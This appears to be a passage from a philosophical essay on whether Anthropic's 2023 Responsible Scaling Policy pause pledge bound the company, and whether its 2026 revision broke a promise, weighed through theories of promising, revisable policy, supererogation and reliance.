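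Release from a promise is harder to obtain when more people hold it. If everyone at risk is a promisee, the company would need the consent of billions of people, and a single person could hold it to a pledge that had become pointless or even harmful. Opponents of the promise view can reasonably say that no sensible company would have agreed to that. A defender can reply that promises bind only pro tanto, meaning that stronger reasons can override them, so a company could justifiably drop a harmful pledge without anybody's consent. The company could also have named an outside body with the power to release it.

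Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks a little like such a body, but the board only had to consult it, and the public did not appoint the trustees. Hobbes thought that a person bound only to himself is not bound at all, because "he that can bind, can release". If only Anthropic could release itself from its pledge, the same argument would apply.

### Vows without a promisee

Perhaps the pledge can bind without a promisee. Doctors who swear the Hippocratic oath bind themselves in some way, although their future patients are absent and cannot release them from it. Aquinas treated vows as promises to God, but some recent philosophers explain oaths and vows without a promisee. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath is a separate kind of voluntary obligation, owed to no particular party. Alida Liberman treats oaths and vows as resolutions that allow no exceptions, and she holds that some vows cannot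 be revoked.

If the company in the eight-week case made a vow, there is no need to show that anyone accepted it. But then nobody in particular can claim to be the victim when the company breaks it. The biosecurity group could say that the company had broken its vow, but not that the company had wronged the group. A vow of Liberman's sort would also be stricter than an ordinary promise, because no one could waive it. It is hard to believe that a company meant to bind itself that strictly in a policy it expected to amend.

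A solemn public statement may not be a promise. Elizabeth Brake argues that wedding vows cannot be promises, because divorce would then break a promise. Other philosophers disagree, and a critic could reply that divorce sometimes does break a promise, though often with good reason. A company using Brake's argument would also have to explain why its pledge is like a marriage that either side may leave, when the public had no part in setting the pledge's terms.

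### Whether a company can promise

This view assumes that a company can make a promise. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, holds that corporations are agents in a straightforward sense. When a club acts, we can say that its members act, but a corporation has no comparable class of members, so we have little option but to speak of it as a separate entity. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues instead that treating corporations as moral agents is a mistake, that this mistake has made the movement for corporate social responsibility impotent, and that the movement's aims might do better as political goals.

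The disagreement affects whom critics can blame. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, was not working at Anthropic when it made the pledge. If only individuals can promise, he broke no promise of his own, and critics would have to direct their complaint at the people who wrote or endorsed the 2023 policy. If the company itself can promise, the change of staff is irrelevant, just as a company still owes a bank loan after the manager who signed for it leaves. Ordinary commercial practice supports the view that companies can bind themselves, since they enter into contracts and expect to be held to the terms. An exception for safety alone would look self-serving. But courts enforce contracts, and someone who doubts that companies are moral agents could accept that the loan is binding and still deny that a company can owe anything beyond what the law enforces.

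### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, bases much of his case on what Anthropic's staff told people. In remarks that Zvi quotes, Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". The image comes from Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast and ignored his later orders to release him. Some employees also said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers.

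Habryka's main public example is a 2023 exchange. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the 2026 change, Hubinger said he had only been describing the conditions as written and had not claimed that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do, and quoting the policy answers that only if the company is bound to follow it. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

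Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka's example takes Hubinger out of context, but concedes that much of the original text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, made Anthropic's commitments sound far more ironclad than the current policy does. He says this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted poorly. His concession supports Habryka's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check. It doesn't quite establish a corporate promise, since an employee chatting at an event may have no authority to bind the company. The employees' statements are better evidence of how Anthropic let people understand its published words.

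The commenter aysja, replying to Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that readers expected Anthropic only to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, and that few would have predicted it would remove the if-then commitments altogether. In aysja's view, removing them broke "a meaningful promise" that people had used in making career decisions.

Karnofsky answers that other major projects of his changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. Another commenter objects that a project turning out differently is not the same as making safety commitments and then violating them. Karnofsky's own expectations also settle little, because Principle F concerns what Anthropic knowingly led others to expect. He concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, although Anthropic could always revise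 the policy, it was "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself to the mast.

Karnofsky also says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. Plans matter less to the promise view than they may seem to, since the man with the embarrassing story had made none. But it is fair to ask who promised what, and the best answer is probably the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic itself, rather than an individual employee, wrote that it would pause.

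Anthropic could also argue that its pledge was conditional and the condition never arose. By its own account, it had not yet reached the point of having to pause while careless rivals went ahead, so it never failed to pause when a pause was due. But withdrawing a pledge early can still break it. If an insurer promises ten years of cover and cancels the policy the year before a fire, it hasn't refused a claim, but it has taken away something the customer was entitled to. Zvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and still thinks it broke its promises. These positions are consistent on the promise view, because notice makes a breach less damaging but doesn't release Anthropic from its promise.

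Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the pledge. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it, but he still wants Anthropic held accountable. Zvi reports that essentially nobody on the critics' side argues for a senseless pause just because Anthropic had said it would pause. These positions are consistent with the promise view, because a person who has promised something foolish can be right to back out and still have to answer for having promised it.

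Habryka thinks part of that accountability concerns the words Anthropic may now use. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to certain risk reports under the new policy, Habryka objected that "intending" was the honest term. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Zvi thought even that was too strong.

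## The view that the pledge was a policy open to revision

Habryka wants Anthropic to write "intending" where it writes "committed". A defender of the company could reply that it was only ever stating its intentions. On this view, a safety framework records how a company currently plans to work and includes a procedure for changing the plan. A company that follows the procedure breaks no commitment, just as a library that changes its opening hours does not wrong the people who liked the old ones.

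An organization that is free to change its policy must still follow it until the change is made, just as a library must open at nine for as long as the sign on its door says nine. The view is therefore a better defense of Anthropic, which amended its policy first, than of the company in the eight-week case. Even if that company had promised nothing, it left a false statement about its testing uncorrected.

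### Intending, announcing and promising

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention, unlike even a strong wish, settles what a person will do. Someone who intends to catch the early train sets an alarm and doesn't reconsider when it rings. Bratman treats a policy as a general intention, such as always wearing a seat belt, and allows that a person can set a policy aside in an unusual case without giving it up.

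A woman who intends to run every morning and later gives up wrongs nobody, even if she is a little fickle. Intentions do need some stability, because people who reconsider everything can't plan.

If a woman tells her neighbour that she runs at seven, she is obliged to be truthful about her plans. If the neighbour starts joining her, she should probably mention it when she stops. But the neighbour still can't insist that she run, because she hasn't made a promise such as "I'll train with you until your race in May".

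People's wording often leaves it unclear whether they are making a commitment or stating an intention. An appendix to Anthropic's current policy is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", yet in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky describes that material as "trying to signal intentions".

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky says he always thought of the original policy as a "v1" that Anthropic would keep improving. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He had already described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, where he warned that many of the then-current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

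He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. When METR introduced the general idea in 2023, with his help, it suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if careless rivals rushed ahead. A company that did so was supposed to exhaust the alternatives first and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky mainly objects to thresholds that a company fixes years in advance. The old approach depended on tests showing fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to stay in this "grey zone" for a long time, and he thinks a company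 that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

People generally took the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

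Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's goal of making its models hard to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) for weapons work was one such target, and it got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The goals for the next level led only to long shots, or to gradual improvements and the hope that the deadline was far off. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record.

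The last part of his argument concerns the policies' purpose. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, and he argues that none of his aims needed ironclad commitments because the embarrassment of missing a public target would be enough. Anthropic adopted its policy when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak, and those prospects then faded. Hubinger, who had defended the clarity of the pledge in 2023, now says that the case for such policies depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that people should give that case less weight. Thomas is more positive, because Anthropic's voluntary trial exposed the trouble with precise thresholds before any legislature wrote such thresholds into law.

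The policy was a first version and Anthropic had reserved the right to change it, and both points bear on whether the pledge was a promise. Much of the rest of the argument shows that the pledge was unwise, which doesn't settle that question. The aim of informing regulation doesn't settle it either, since a restaurant that promises nurses a free dinner for publicity still owes them the dinner.

Karnofsky's own primer is awkward for him on those points. In it he defined if-then commitments as including a delay "if needed", and told readers that Anthropic's policy "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed". He included a sample escape clause in case a rival was pulling ahead, but a reader would hardly have gathered that the company might remove the pause altogether. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent with him, but complains that other Anthropic employees never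 told him the company would keep to its policy only if its competitors adopted similar ones.

A company that drops a commitment to pause can still pause. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic held back its new models in November 2026, though no general pledge required it to. In April, Zvi had feared that Anthropic would use its rivals' conduct to excuse going ahead almost regardless of risk, and he promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. The six-week delay to general release may be too short to count, but it fits Karnofsky's claim that a company can make such decisions case by case.

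### An undefined word

The policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Anthropic when it had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that Ó hÉigeartaigh was assuming more precision than had ever existed. He said no version of the policy was particularly clear about what a "commitment" was, how to read one in a document that the company expected to amend, or what would follow from violating it. The early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through", and no secret internal version resolved them. Staff relied on what the authors had meant and on something like case law.

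Thomas is probably right about the documents, but the ambiguity may not help Anthropic. The company chose the word "commit" and could have defined it. Courts often read an unclear term in a contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could most easily have prevented the confusion. A similar rule seems fair here, at least for readers who took the word in its ordinary sense.

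On Thomas's account, the policy binds Anthropic until the company changes it. He thinks Anthropic does abide by whatever its published policy says at the time, and that people should criticise it loudly when it fails to.

### Whether a revisable commitment is a commitment

Habryka thinks commitments don't work this way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he imagines a LessWrong user who worries that the site might share private messages with outsiders. In his example, he tells the user that the privacy policy very clearly commits the site never to do so. A week later, he changes the policy under a clause that allows revisions, then shares the messages. When the user complains, he explains that he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time.

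A website that applies a new policy to messages its users have already written is a good analogy for Anthropic's change to its pledge, though the website's change looks worse. The users wrote those messages under the old policy and can't take them back. The website would have treated them better by applying the new rules only to future messages. Anthropic's change is closer to that because it came before any pause was due, but people may already have made decisions based on the pledge that they couldn't reverse.

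Whether Habryka is right depends on how free the company was to change its pledge. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that the rent will stay at £900 for two years.

A landlord who adds "unless I change my mind" has told the tenant something about his plans but promised nothing. The 2023 revision clause came close to this, since it put no limit on what Anthropic's board could change. Karnofsky objects that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes a rewrite he began pushing for in February 2025 and finished a year later. But a man who agonises for a year before going back on his word has still gone back on it. The effort shows that Anthropic took the decision seriously, but not that outsiders had any control over the result.

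Suppose instead that the landlord says "unless the council raises my property tax". That is a real promise with a stated limit, and if the tax doesn't rise, the tenant can hold him to £900. An escape clause works in the same way, so Habryka's objection doesn't apply to it. Anthropic had such a clause and could have waited for a rival to trigger it. Karnofsky considered this but leaned against it, because staff would have had two incompatible safety plans in the meantime and other companies might have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. These are sensible reasons for acting early, but because Anthropic acted before the clause was triggered, it can't treat the clause as permission, just as the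 landlord can't raise the rent this year on the grounds that the council may raise the tax next year.

The landlord might also say that he'll review the rent "as the cost of repairs becomes clearer". He has kept some discretion, but only for a certain kind of reason. He may charge more if the roof turns out to be rotten, but not because the flat next door rents for £1,200. This is roughly how aysja understood Anthropic's pledge, as one the company would adjust as it learned more about safeguards. Such a pledge can bind a company even though the company may amend it.

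Some of Anthropic's reasons for the revision came from experience with the policy. The company found that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure and that fixed thresholds put pressure on the people measuring them, as one would expect it to learn from a first version. The behaviour of rivals is more an outside circumstance than a lesson of this kind. Anthropic's official explanation leads with competition, whereas Karnofsky says the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, and that the poor outlook for regulation was not recent news. If the company could revise the policy only in light of what it had learned, Karnofsky's explanation is the better defence.

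Even if the pledge was open to revision, that may not justify dropping its red lines. A smoke alarm that gives false readings is a reason to buy a better one, and aysja objects that Anthropic responded to the difficulty of drawing red lines by removing them. Karnofsky answers that he has "very low confidence" in anyone's ability to write down in advance when a unilateral pause would be a good idea, because so much depends on the politics and evidence at the time. He has a private document on the circumstances that might call for a pause, and publishing it would let outsiders judge whether a narrower pledge was impossible.

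Karnofsky wants people to judge a change only on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He wants "some friction", but less than this rewrite met. Zvi replies that public anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. If people judge each change afresh, the old pledge doesn't itself count as a reason against the change, and the company only has to win the argument about what to do now. Bratman's account suggests that even an ordinary plan should be harder to revise than that, and Anthropic presented its pledge as more than an ordinary plan.

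### Firm or aspirational

Consumer law offers a way to sort pledges by their wording. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader can mislead consumers by failing to keep a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow and refers to in its marketing. The commitment must be one that "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The failure must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

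The directive defines a code as a set of rules that no law imposes, and it allows a single trader to write and revise one, so a company's own safety policy might qualify. The directive wouldn't help a researcher who took a job because of a pledge, since the researcher wasn't acting as a consumer. But its tests of whether a commitment is firm and can be verified are useful outside the law too. Most of the clauses below come from Anthropic's current policy and Roadmap.

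| Clause | Is it firm? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers will have eight weeks with each new model | Yes | Yes, by asking the testers |
| "We commit to pause training" before capabilities outstrip containment (2023) | Yes | Partly, since the company runs the tests that trigger it |
| "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Yes, as a minimum | Partly, by trying to get past them |
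| A Risk Report every three to six months | Yes | Yes, with a calendar |
| Match outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 | No, a goal | Partly, from Anthropic's own comparison |
| "We will strive to advance these recommendations" | No | Hardly |
| Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | No | No |

The 2023 pause clause was firm, even if outsiders would have struggled to check it. A defender of the policy view therefore has to rely on the revision clause and can't dismiss the pause clause as an aspiration. The directive gives this argument some support, because Article 6(2)(b) concerns traders who fail to comply with a code, and a trader that has properly amended its code may be complying with it. But another part of the same article forbids deceiving consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments", even with factually correct statements. A company that advertises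 a firm pledge and mentions only in the small print that it may withdraw the pledge could breach that rule.

The test also favors vague pledges, since a company that only says it "strives" can't fail it. The EU has closed this gap for environmental claims. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition (EU Directive 2024/825)* (2024), claims about future environmental performance count as misleading unless verifiable commitments and a detailed, realistic plan support them. A similar rule for AI safety would stop companies from taking credit for good intentions alone, though it might also discourage them from announcing their intentions.

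### Notice and an honest account

A company that may revise its policy must still tell people when it does so, and say truthfully what changed and why. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up comparisons for the recent ones. It also keeps an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of Roadmap goals it has completed or meaningfully modified. The archive includes the jailbreak goal with its February wording, its target date and the company's admission that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic met that goal almost three months early, so it had no failure to explain. The archive will be more useful when the company abandons a goal. The web summary of March 2025 did not meet this standard of disclosure, because it left out the withdrawn ASL-4 promise.

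Notice also has to come in time. Thomas recalls that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many of them could see similar drafts for at least three months before its release. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2, which still opened with the old public commitment. A statement of intent is honest only while the speaker has the intention. Anthropic may have had it until the end, since a staff proposal is not a company decision and Zvi reports that the board approved the change only "very recently". But if a woman has told her friends that she is moving to Lisbon and now has serious doubts, she should tell them before they give up their flats to join her. Anthropic could likewise have told the public that the pause pledge was under review before deciding whether to keep it.

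## The view that a pledge beyond duty calls only for justification

A company could admit that its pledge was firm and still deny that it had to keep it. Suppose the new model in the eight-week case is only slightly faster than the last one, so that morality requires only three weeks of outside testing. The other five weeks then went beyond the company's duty, and on this view they still did after the company announced them. People may ask why the company stopped at three weeks when it had pledged eight, but nobody had a right to insist on the other five.

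The policy view depends on how a company words its pledge and what power it keeps to change it, while this view depends on what the company pledges. A company that pledges not to sell its customers' medical records has to keep that pledge, because it mustn't sell them anyway. But if it pledges to do more than its share, it has only set itself a high standard.

### Why the better act can be optional

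Ferry starts with a choice about how to spend fifty dollars. A moral perfectionist gives the money to UNICEF, while everyone else buys shoes. Most people think giving the money away is morally better, but also that buying the shoes is no moral failing. An act beyond duty has to meet both conditions, and it is hard to see how it can, because if donating is morally better, the person who buys the shoes has done worse by moral standards, which sounds like a failing.

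Part of the difficulty is that "ought" is ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "you ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, whereas "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may be binding. Ferry distinguishes what people ought to do from what they are obliged to do. He explains the difference by the reasons for or against demanding an act, blaming someone for not doing it, and asking that person for a justification.

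There can be good reasons to do something without good reasons to demand it, because a demand is itself an act and may be a bad idea. A man may have good reason to invite his widowed neighbour to Christmas dinner. If someone from across the road insisted on it, he could fairly tell them to mind their own business, and the widow would get little pleasure from an invitation obtained that way. Likewise, before the company announced anything, a testing expert might have had excellent reasons to recommend eight weeks but no standing to insist on more than three.

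Ferry doesn't discuss pledges or AI, so the claim that the extra weeks stayed optional after the company pledged them extends his account, and the extension is doubtful. If obligations depend on what other people have reason to demand, a pledge can create an obligation by giving them such a reason. A man who signs up at a charity's stall to donate fifty dollars can't complain when the charity sends him a reminder, though he could if it had picked his name out of the phone book.

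### Two ways of expecting eight weeks

A teacher may predict that a student will hand in his essay late and still expect him to hand it in on time, in the sense that she holds him accountable for doing so. This kind of expectation is normative, and it can persist however often people fail to meet it.

People can also predict an act without holding anyone to it. If a café has served a free biscuit with every coffee for years, a regular customer who doesn't get one will be surprised. He might ask whether the café has run out, but he would look silly demanding one.

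On this view, the extra five weeks are like the biscuit. The announcement gave people good grounds to predict eight weeks of testing, and if the prediction fails, it is natural to ask why. But the café never announced its biscuits. If it had put up a sign offering one with every coffee, the customer could reasonably point to the sign, and a company that writes "we commit" in a published safety policy has done the same as putting up that sign. The comparison therefore works best for measures that a company has taken out of habit and never announced, as with the woman who used to drive her colleague to work.

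### Whether the company owes even an explanation

People may not owe reasons for leaving an optional act undone. Horgan and Timmons (2010) discuss a woman, Olivia, who could do Mary a kindness by phoning her. If Olivia doesn't phone and her husband asks why, she can say she just didn't feel like it. That is an explanation, not an excuse, and Horgan and Timmons think she doesn't need an excuse. In their view, moral reasons can give merit to an act without requiring it, so Olivia would have earned credit by phoning but did nothing wrong by not phoning.

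By contrast, the philosopher Susan Hale thinks people do need an excuse for failing to do acts that are supposedly beyond duty, and takes this as evidence that the acts were duties.

Both positions are a problem for the view that the company owes only an explanation. If Horgan and Timmons are right, an optional act doesn't call for even an explanation. If Hale is right, the need for an excuse suggests that the company had a duty to finish the tests. Ferry's account poses a similar problem because it groups requests for justification with demands and blame. A defender of the view has to show that the pledge gave people grounds to ask for reasons but not grounds to demand the testing.

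The best argument for this is that the company, unlike Olivia, had told people what it would do. If Olivia had said "I'll ring you on Sunday", Mary could fairly ask on Monday why she hadn't, and "I didn't feel like it" would be a rude answer. So telling people about an optional act seems to create a duty to account for it. The dispute is over whether Mary could also complain that Olivia had let her down, and many people would say she could, a little.

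Horgan and Timmons have since described something in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that some acts, such as thanking someone for a present, are morally "expected" without being duties. People earn no praise for doing them, but others may blame them if they don't. The eight weeks might have become expected in this way once the company announced them. If so, the company would still have had no duty to finish them, but others could blame it for not finishing as well as ask it to justify that choice.

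### Bad but not wrong

The philosopher Julia Driver calls an act suberogatory if it is bad to do but not forbidden. Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, retell two of her cases. In one, a train passenger takes a window seat, knowing that this will stop a couple from sitting together. He is within his rights, but taking the seat is a bit mean. In the other, a friend who once helped you move house now needs help with her own move. You never agreed to return the favour, and saying you are obliged to seems too strong, but refusing is still bad if you have nothing else on.

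The owed-favour case is quite close to the eight-week case. The company gained goodwill when it announced the tests. Even if nobody had a right to the last five weeks of testing, it was shabby to take the goodwill and skip them.

In *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver also denies that blame requires wrongdoing, arguing that people can deserve blame for insisting on their rights when the balance of moral reasons suggests that they shouldn't. A company that answers its critics by pointing out that the testing was voluntary is insisting on its rights in this way. If Driver is right, the critics may blame the company without first proving that it broke an obligation. Darwall, who treats the link with blame as part of the concept of obligation, would presumably disagree.

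Benn's *The Enemy of the Good* (2018) stays closer to the usual view. Benn thinks it is never legitimate to sanction someone simply for leaving a supererogatory act undone, but that a sanction may be appropriate because of the person's reason for not doing it or what the person did instead. Critics could therefore blame the company for releasing early merely to spoil a rival's launch, without blaming it for the missing five weeks themselves.

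Other philosophers doubt that the category contains much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the examples tend to be trivial, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, and that morality forbids plainly vicious acts. Hallie Liberto rejects the category outright in *Denying the Suberogatory*. As Atkins and Nance explain her position, she distinguishes wrongs that violate rights, which other people have a moral reason to prevent, from "mere wrongs", which violate no rights and which there may be no reason to prevent. If one of the couple on the train is about to leave for a war, it is simply wrong for another passenger to take the window seat, though nobody should drag that passenger out of it.

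Atkins and Nance reply that an act is hardly forbidden if there is no reason to prevent it. They add that Liberto's method would eliminate supererogation too, because one could equally say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is fulfilling a "mere duty", which nobody has a reason to make him fulfil.

Their reply suggests sorting versions of the eight-week case by whether anyone had a reason to stop the release at week three. Probably nobody had a reason to stop the slightly faster model, so "bad but not wrong" may be a fair description of its release. If the model might have helped a novice make a weapon, regulators had a strong reason to stop it, and the release was worse than shabby. However, most of this difference comes from the danger of the model, so the test is weak evidence about whether the pledge was binding.

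### Optional acts with conditions attached

Nobody has to drive, but anyone who does must wear a seatbelt. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, use this example to show that people can have obligations that depend on an optional choice. Similarly, a company might be free to refuse outside testing but, if it chooses testing, be obliged to do it in a certain way.

*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) describes a more dramatic case, devised by Joe Horton. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. But saving only one child seems wrong, because you could have saved the other without giving up anything more. So it can be wrong to do some good even when it would have been permissible to do none.

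A company therefore can't clear itself just by saying that it tested for longer than anyone required. Suppose outside testing was optional, but trouble at a data centre had delayed the release until week eight anyway. The company could have left the model with the testers for the remaining five weeks at almost no cost, so on Pummer's reasoning it was wrong to take it away. It would also have been wrong to give them a weaker version if the real one was just as easy to supply. Ordinarily, though, another five weeks of testing means five weeks of lost sales, and Horton's case doesn't show that the company must bear that cost.

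An act can be required even if it involves a large sacrifice. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Pummer says that people can be required to make substantial sacrifices to save strangers, even distant ones.

Muñoz and Pummer also describe a collapsing building in which you can save one of two strangers without harm to yourself, but would lose your legs if you saved both. You needn't save both, but if you won't, you must save one. By the same reasoning, a company that won't accept the full eight weeks must still do whatever is useful and places little burden on it. It could, for instance, let the testers finish after the release and fix the faults they find.

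Horton noticed a puzzle in the case of the two children. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, then someone who refuses to save both seems obliged to save neither. In the eight-week case, this would mean telling a company that won't provide eight weeks to provide none. Pummer thinks the inference fails, and imagines two buttons, each of which drops whoever presses it into a pit of red-hot coals. One saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred plus another child's foot. It is wrong to press the first, because the second would save the foot too with no more harm to the person pressing it. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second to let all hundred children die. Pummer concludes that a person who isn't going to do the best thing may do either the next best thing or nothing. Critics can therefore condemn the company for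 stopping at three weeks without implying that it should have skipped the tests.

Horton's own solution is closer to the question of pledges. He argues that someone who is willing to give up their arms to save one child can no longer use that loss as a reason not to save both, and so ought to save both. Similarly, one could argue that a company that announced eight weeks was willing to accept the delay, and can't now give it as its reason for stopping.

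Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's solution. First, everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the solution implies that nobody who helps others at some cost ever goes beyond duty. Second, it implies that less is required of stingy people than of generous people. A rival that would never have considered outside testing would be held to a lower standard than a company that sincerely meant to do it. A defender of the promise view can accept that difference because only one of the companies gave its word, but willingness alone seems a poor reason for it.

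Horton and Pummer use these arguments to show that people who give to charity must often choose the more effective one. Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. Even if it does, the resulting obligations would apply equally to a company that had made no pledge, so the arguments don't show that pledges are binding.

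Perhaps the optional act is making the pledge. A company doesn't have to announce eight weeks of testing, but if it does, it takes on an obligation, just as anyone who chooses to drive must wear a seatbelt. The two views then disagree about what the obligation is. On the promise view, the company must carry out the tests, while a defender of the justification view would say that it must either carry them out or explain why it didn't. The idea of a conditional obligation doesn't settle which view is right.

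### Whether pledging makes an optional act owed

The main objection is that a promise can make people owe what they were previously free not to do, as with the aunt who promised driving lessons. Kawall (2005), in *Promising and Supererogation*, relies on the principles that promising to do something normally creates a pro tanto obligation to do it, and that an act that simply fulfils an obligation isn't supererogatory. Kawall imagines someone who promises to help paint a neighbour's house and forgets, but offers to help when they see her start work. The offer is kind, but the helper is only doing what they had to do, especially if the neighbour was relying on them. If the company's announcement was a promise, completing the eight weeks would likewise have been no more than it owed.

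David Heyd accepts that someone who promises to go beyond duty is then obliged to do what they promised, though parts of his view may seem to support the company. *Promise-Making and Supererogation* (2023) argues that making a promise is typically supererogatory, and that the promised act can still be described that way afterwards. Heyd distinguishes the act's content from its moral status, so a promised lift to the airport is still generous, but the driver now owes it. In an earlier exchange, Kawall complained that Heyd had altered the puzzle he was trying to solve, which concerned promises simply to do something supererogatory. That dispute doesn't affect the company, because it promised a specific act, and Kawall and Heyd agree that a promise creates an obligation.

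According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz thinks an act is supererogatory when a person has good, even conclusive, reason to do it but is permitted not to act on that reason. Before the announcement, the company could set aside the reasons for longer testing. If the announcement was a promise, the company gave up that permission and, on Raz's account of promising, accepted a duty to ignore most of the reasons against longer testing.

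Even if a pledged act is generous, it doesn't follow that the pledge binds only weakly, as a defender might say. A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Muñoz and Pummer discuss, shows why. In it, you can keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, stay at home, or save a stranger's life at great personal sacrifice. You may stay at home rather than save the stranger, because the sacrifice is so great, and you may miss the lunch to save the stranger. But you may not miss the lunch to stay at home, because you owe it to your friend to go, even though saving a life matters far more than lunch.

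Similarly, the company could decline to spend a fortune securing hospital software for free. It might be justified in cutting the pledged tests short to do that work, but that doesn't mean it may cut them short merely to save money.

A defender who concedes that the pledge created even a light obligation has abandoned the view. In the case of the slightly faster model, the obligation may well have been light because nobody badly needed the extra five weeks. But the company would still have breached it, and might owe more than an explanation of its reasons.

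Turning every generous pledge into a duty may also be counterproductive. Archer, in *What's the use of non-moral supererogation?*, describes Urmson's claim that Prohibition asked too much of Americans, who got used to breaking the law and lost some respect for it. Archer also cites Benn's comparison with perfectionists, who may put off or abandon tasks because they demand too much of themselves. Companies might react to strict duties by pledging less, as Karnofsky says he would have done.

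However, Prohibition bound people who had never agreed to it, whereas the company chose its own figure and could have announced four weeks instead. Urmson also thought that society should put special pressure on people to do the things it can't function without, and keeping one's word is plausibly one of those things.

A defender of this view has a stronger case if they say that a public pledge is a commitment either to do something or to explain why not. The Seoul commitments of 2024 come close to this in places, since they include a duty to explain changes. If the company in the eight-week case had announced "eight weeks for each new model, or a public explanation before release", it could have stopped at three weeks, published its reasons before release and kept its word in full.

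The company's actual announcement did not include the option of explaining instead of testing, so a defender of this view has to read that option into it. The defender also has to say why the company must explain. If it must because it pledged to, then a pledge can oblige a company to do something otherwise optional, and it is hard to see why a pledge to test would not do the same. The duty to explain would therefore need another basis, perhaps that people had been counting on the tests.

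## The view that the wrong lies in misleading those who relied

Suppose a hospital plans to install the company's new model on the day of its release. It would usually run its own tests first, but it skips them because it has read the company's announcement that outside testers will have eight weeks with the model. The company releases the model after three weeks without telling anyone that it cut the testing short, and the hospital installs it with a flaw that the testers would have found in week five. On this view, the company is at fault, whether or not its announcement was a promise, because it led the hospital to count on the full eight weeks of testing and then let it install the model without them.

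Someone who holds this view doesn't have to say who accepted the pledge or who could have released the company from it. But unlike someone who holds the promise view, they must show that people reasonably counted on the pledge, that the company should have known they would, and that those people ended up worse off.

### Due care and loss prevention

Scanlon thinks people can wrong each other in this way even where nobody has a practice of promising. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) cites one of his examples as a challenge to Hume. In the example, a man gets a stranger to return his spear by leading the stranger to expect a boomerang back, but then doesn't return it. The man has plainly cheated the stranger, even though neither has promised anything.

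Scanlon's Principle M, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes it, forbids manipulating someone into acting by leading them to expect something in return that one has no intention of providing. To use it against Anthropic, critics would have to show that the company never meant to pause. Hubinger predicted in 2023 that the commitments might well force a pause one day, which suggests that at least some of its staff did mean to.

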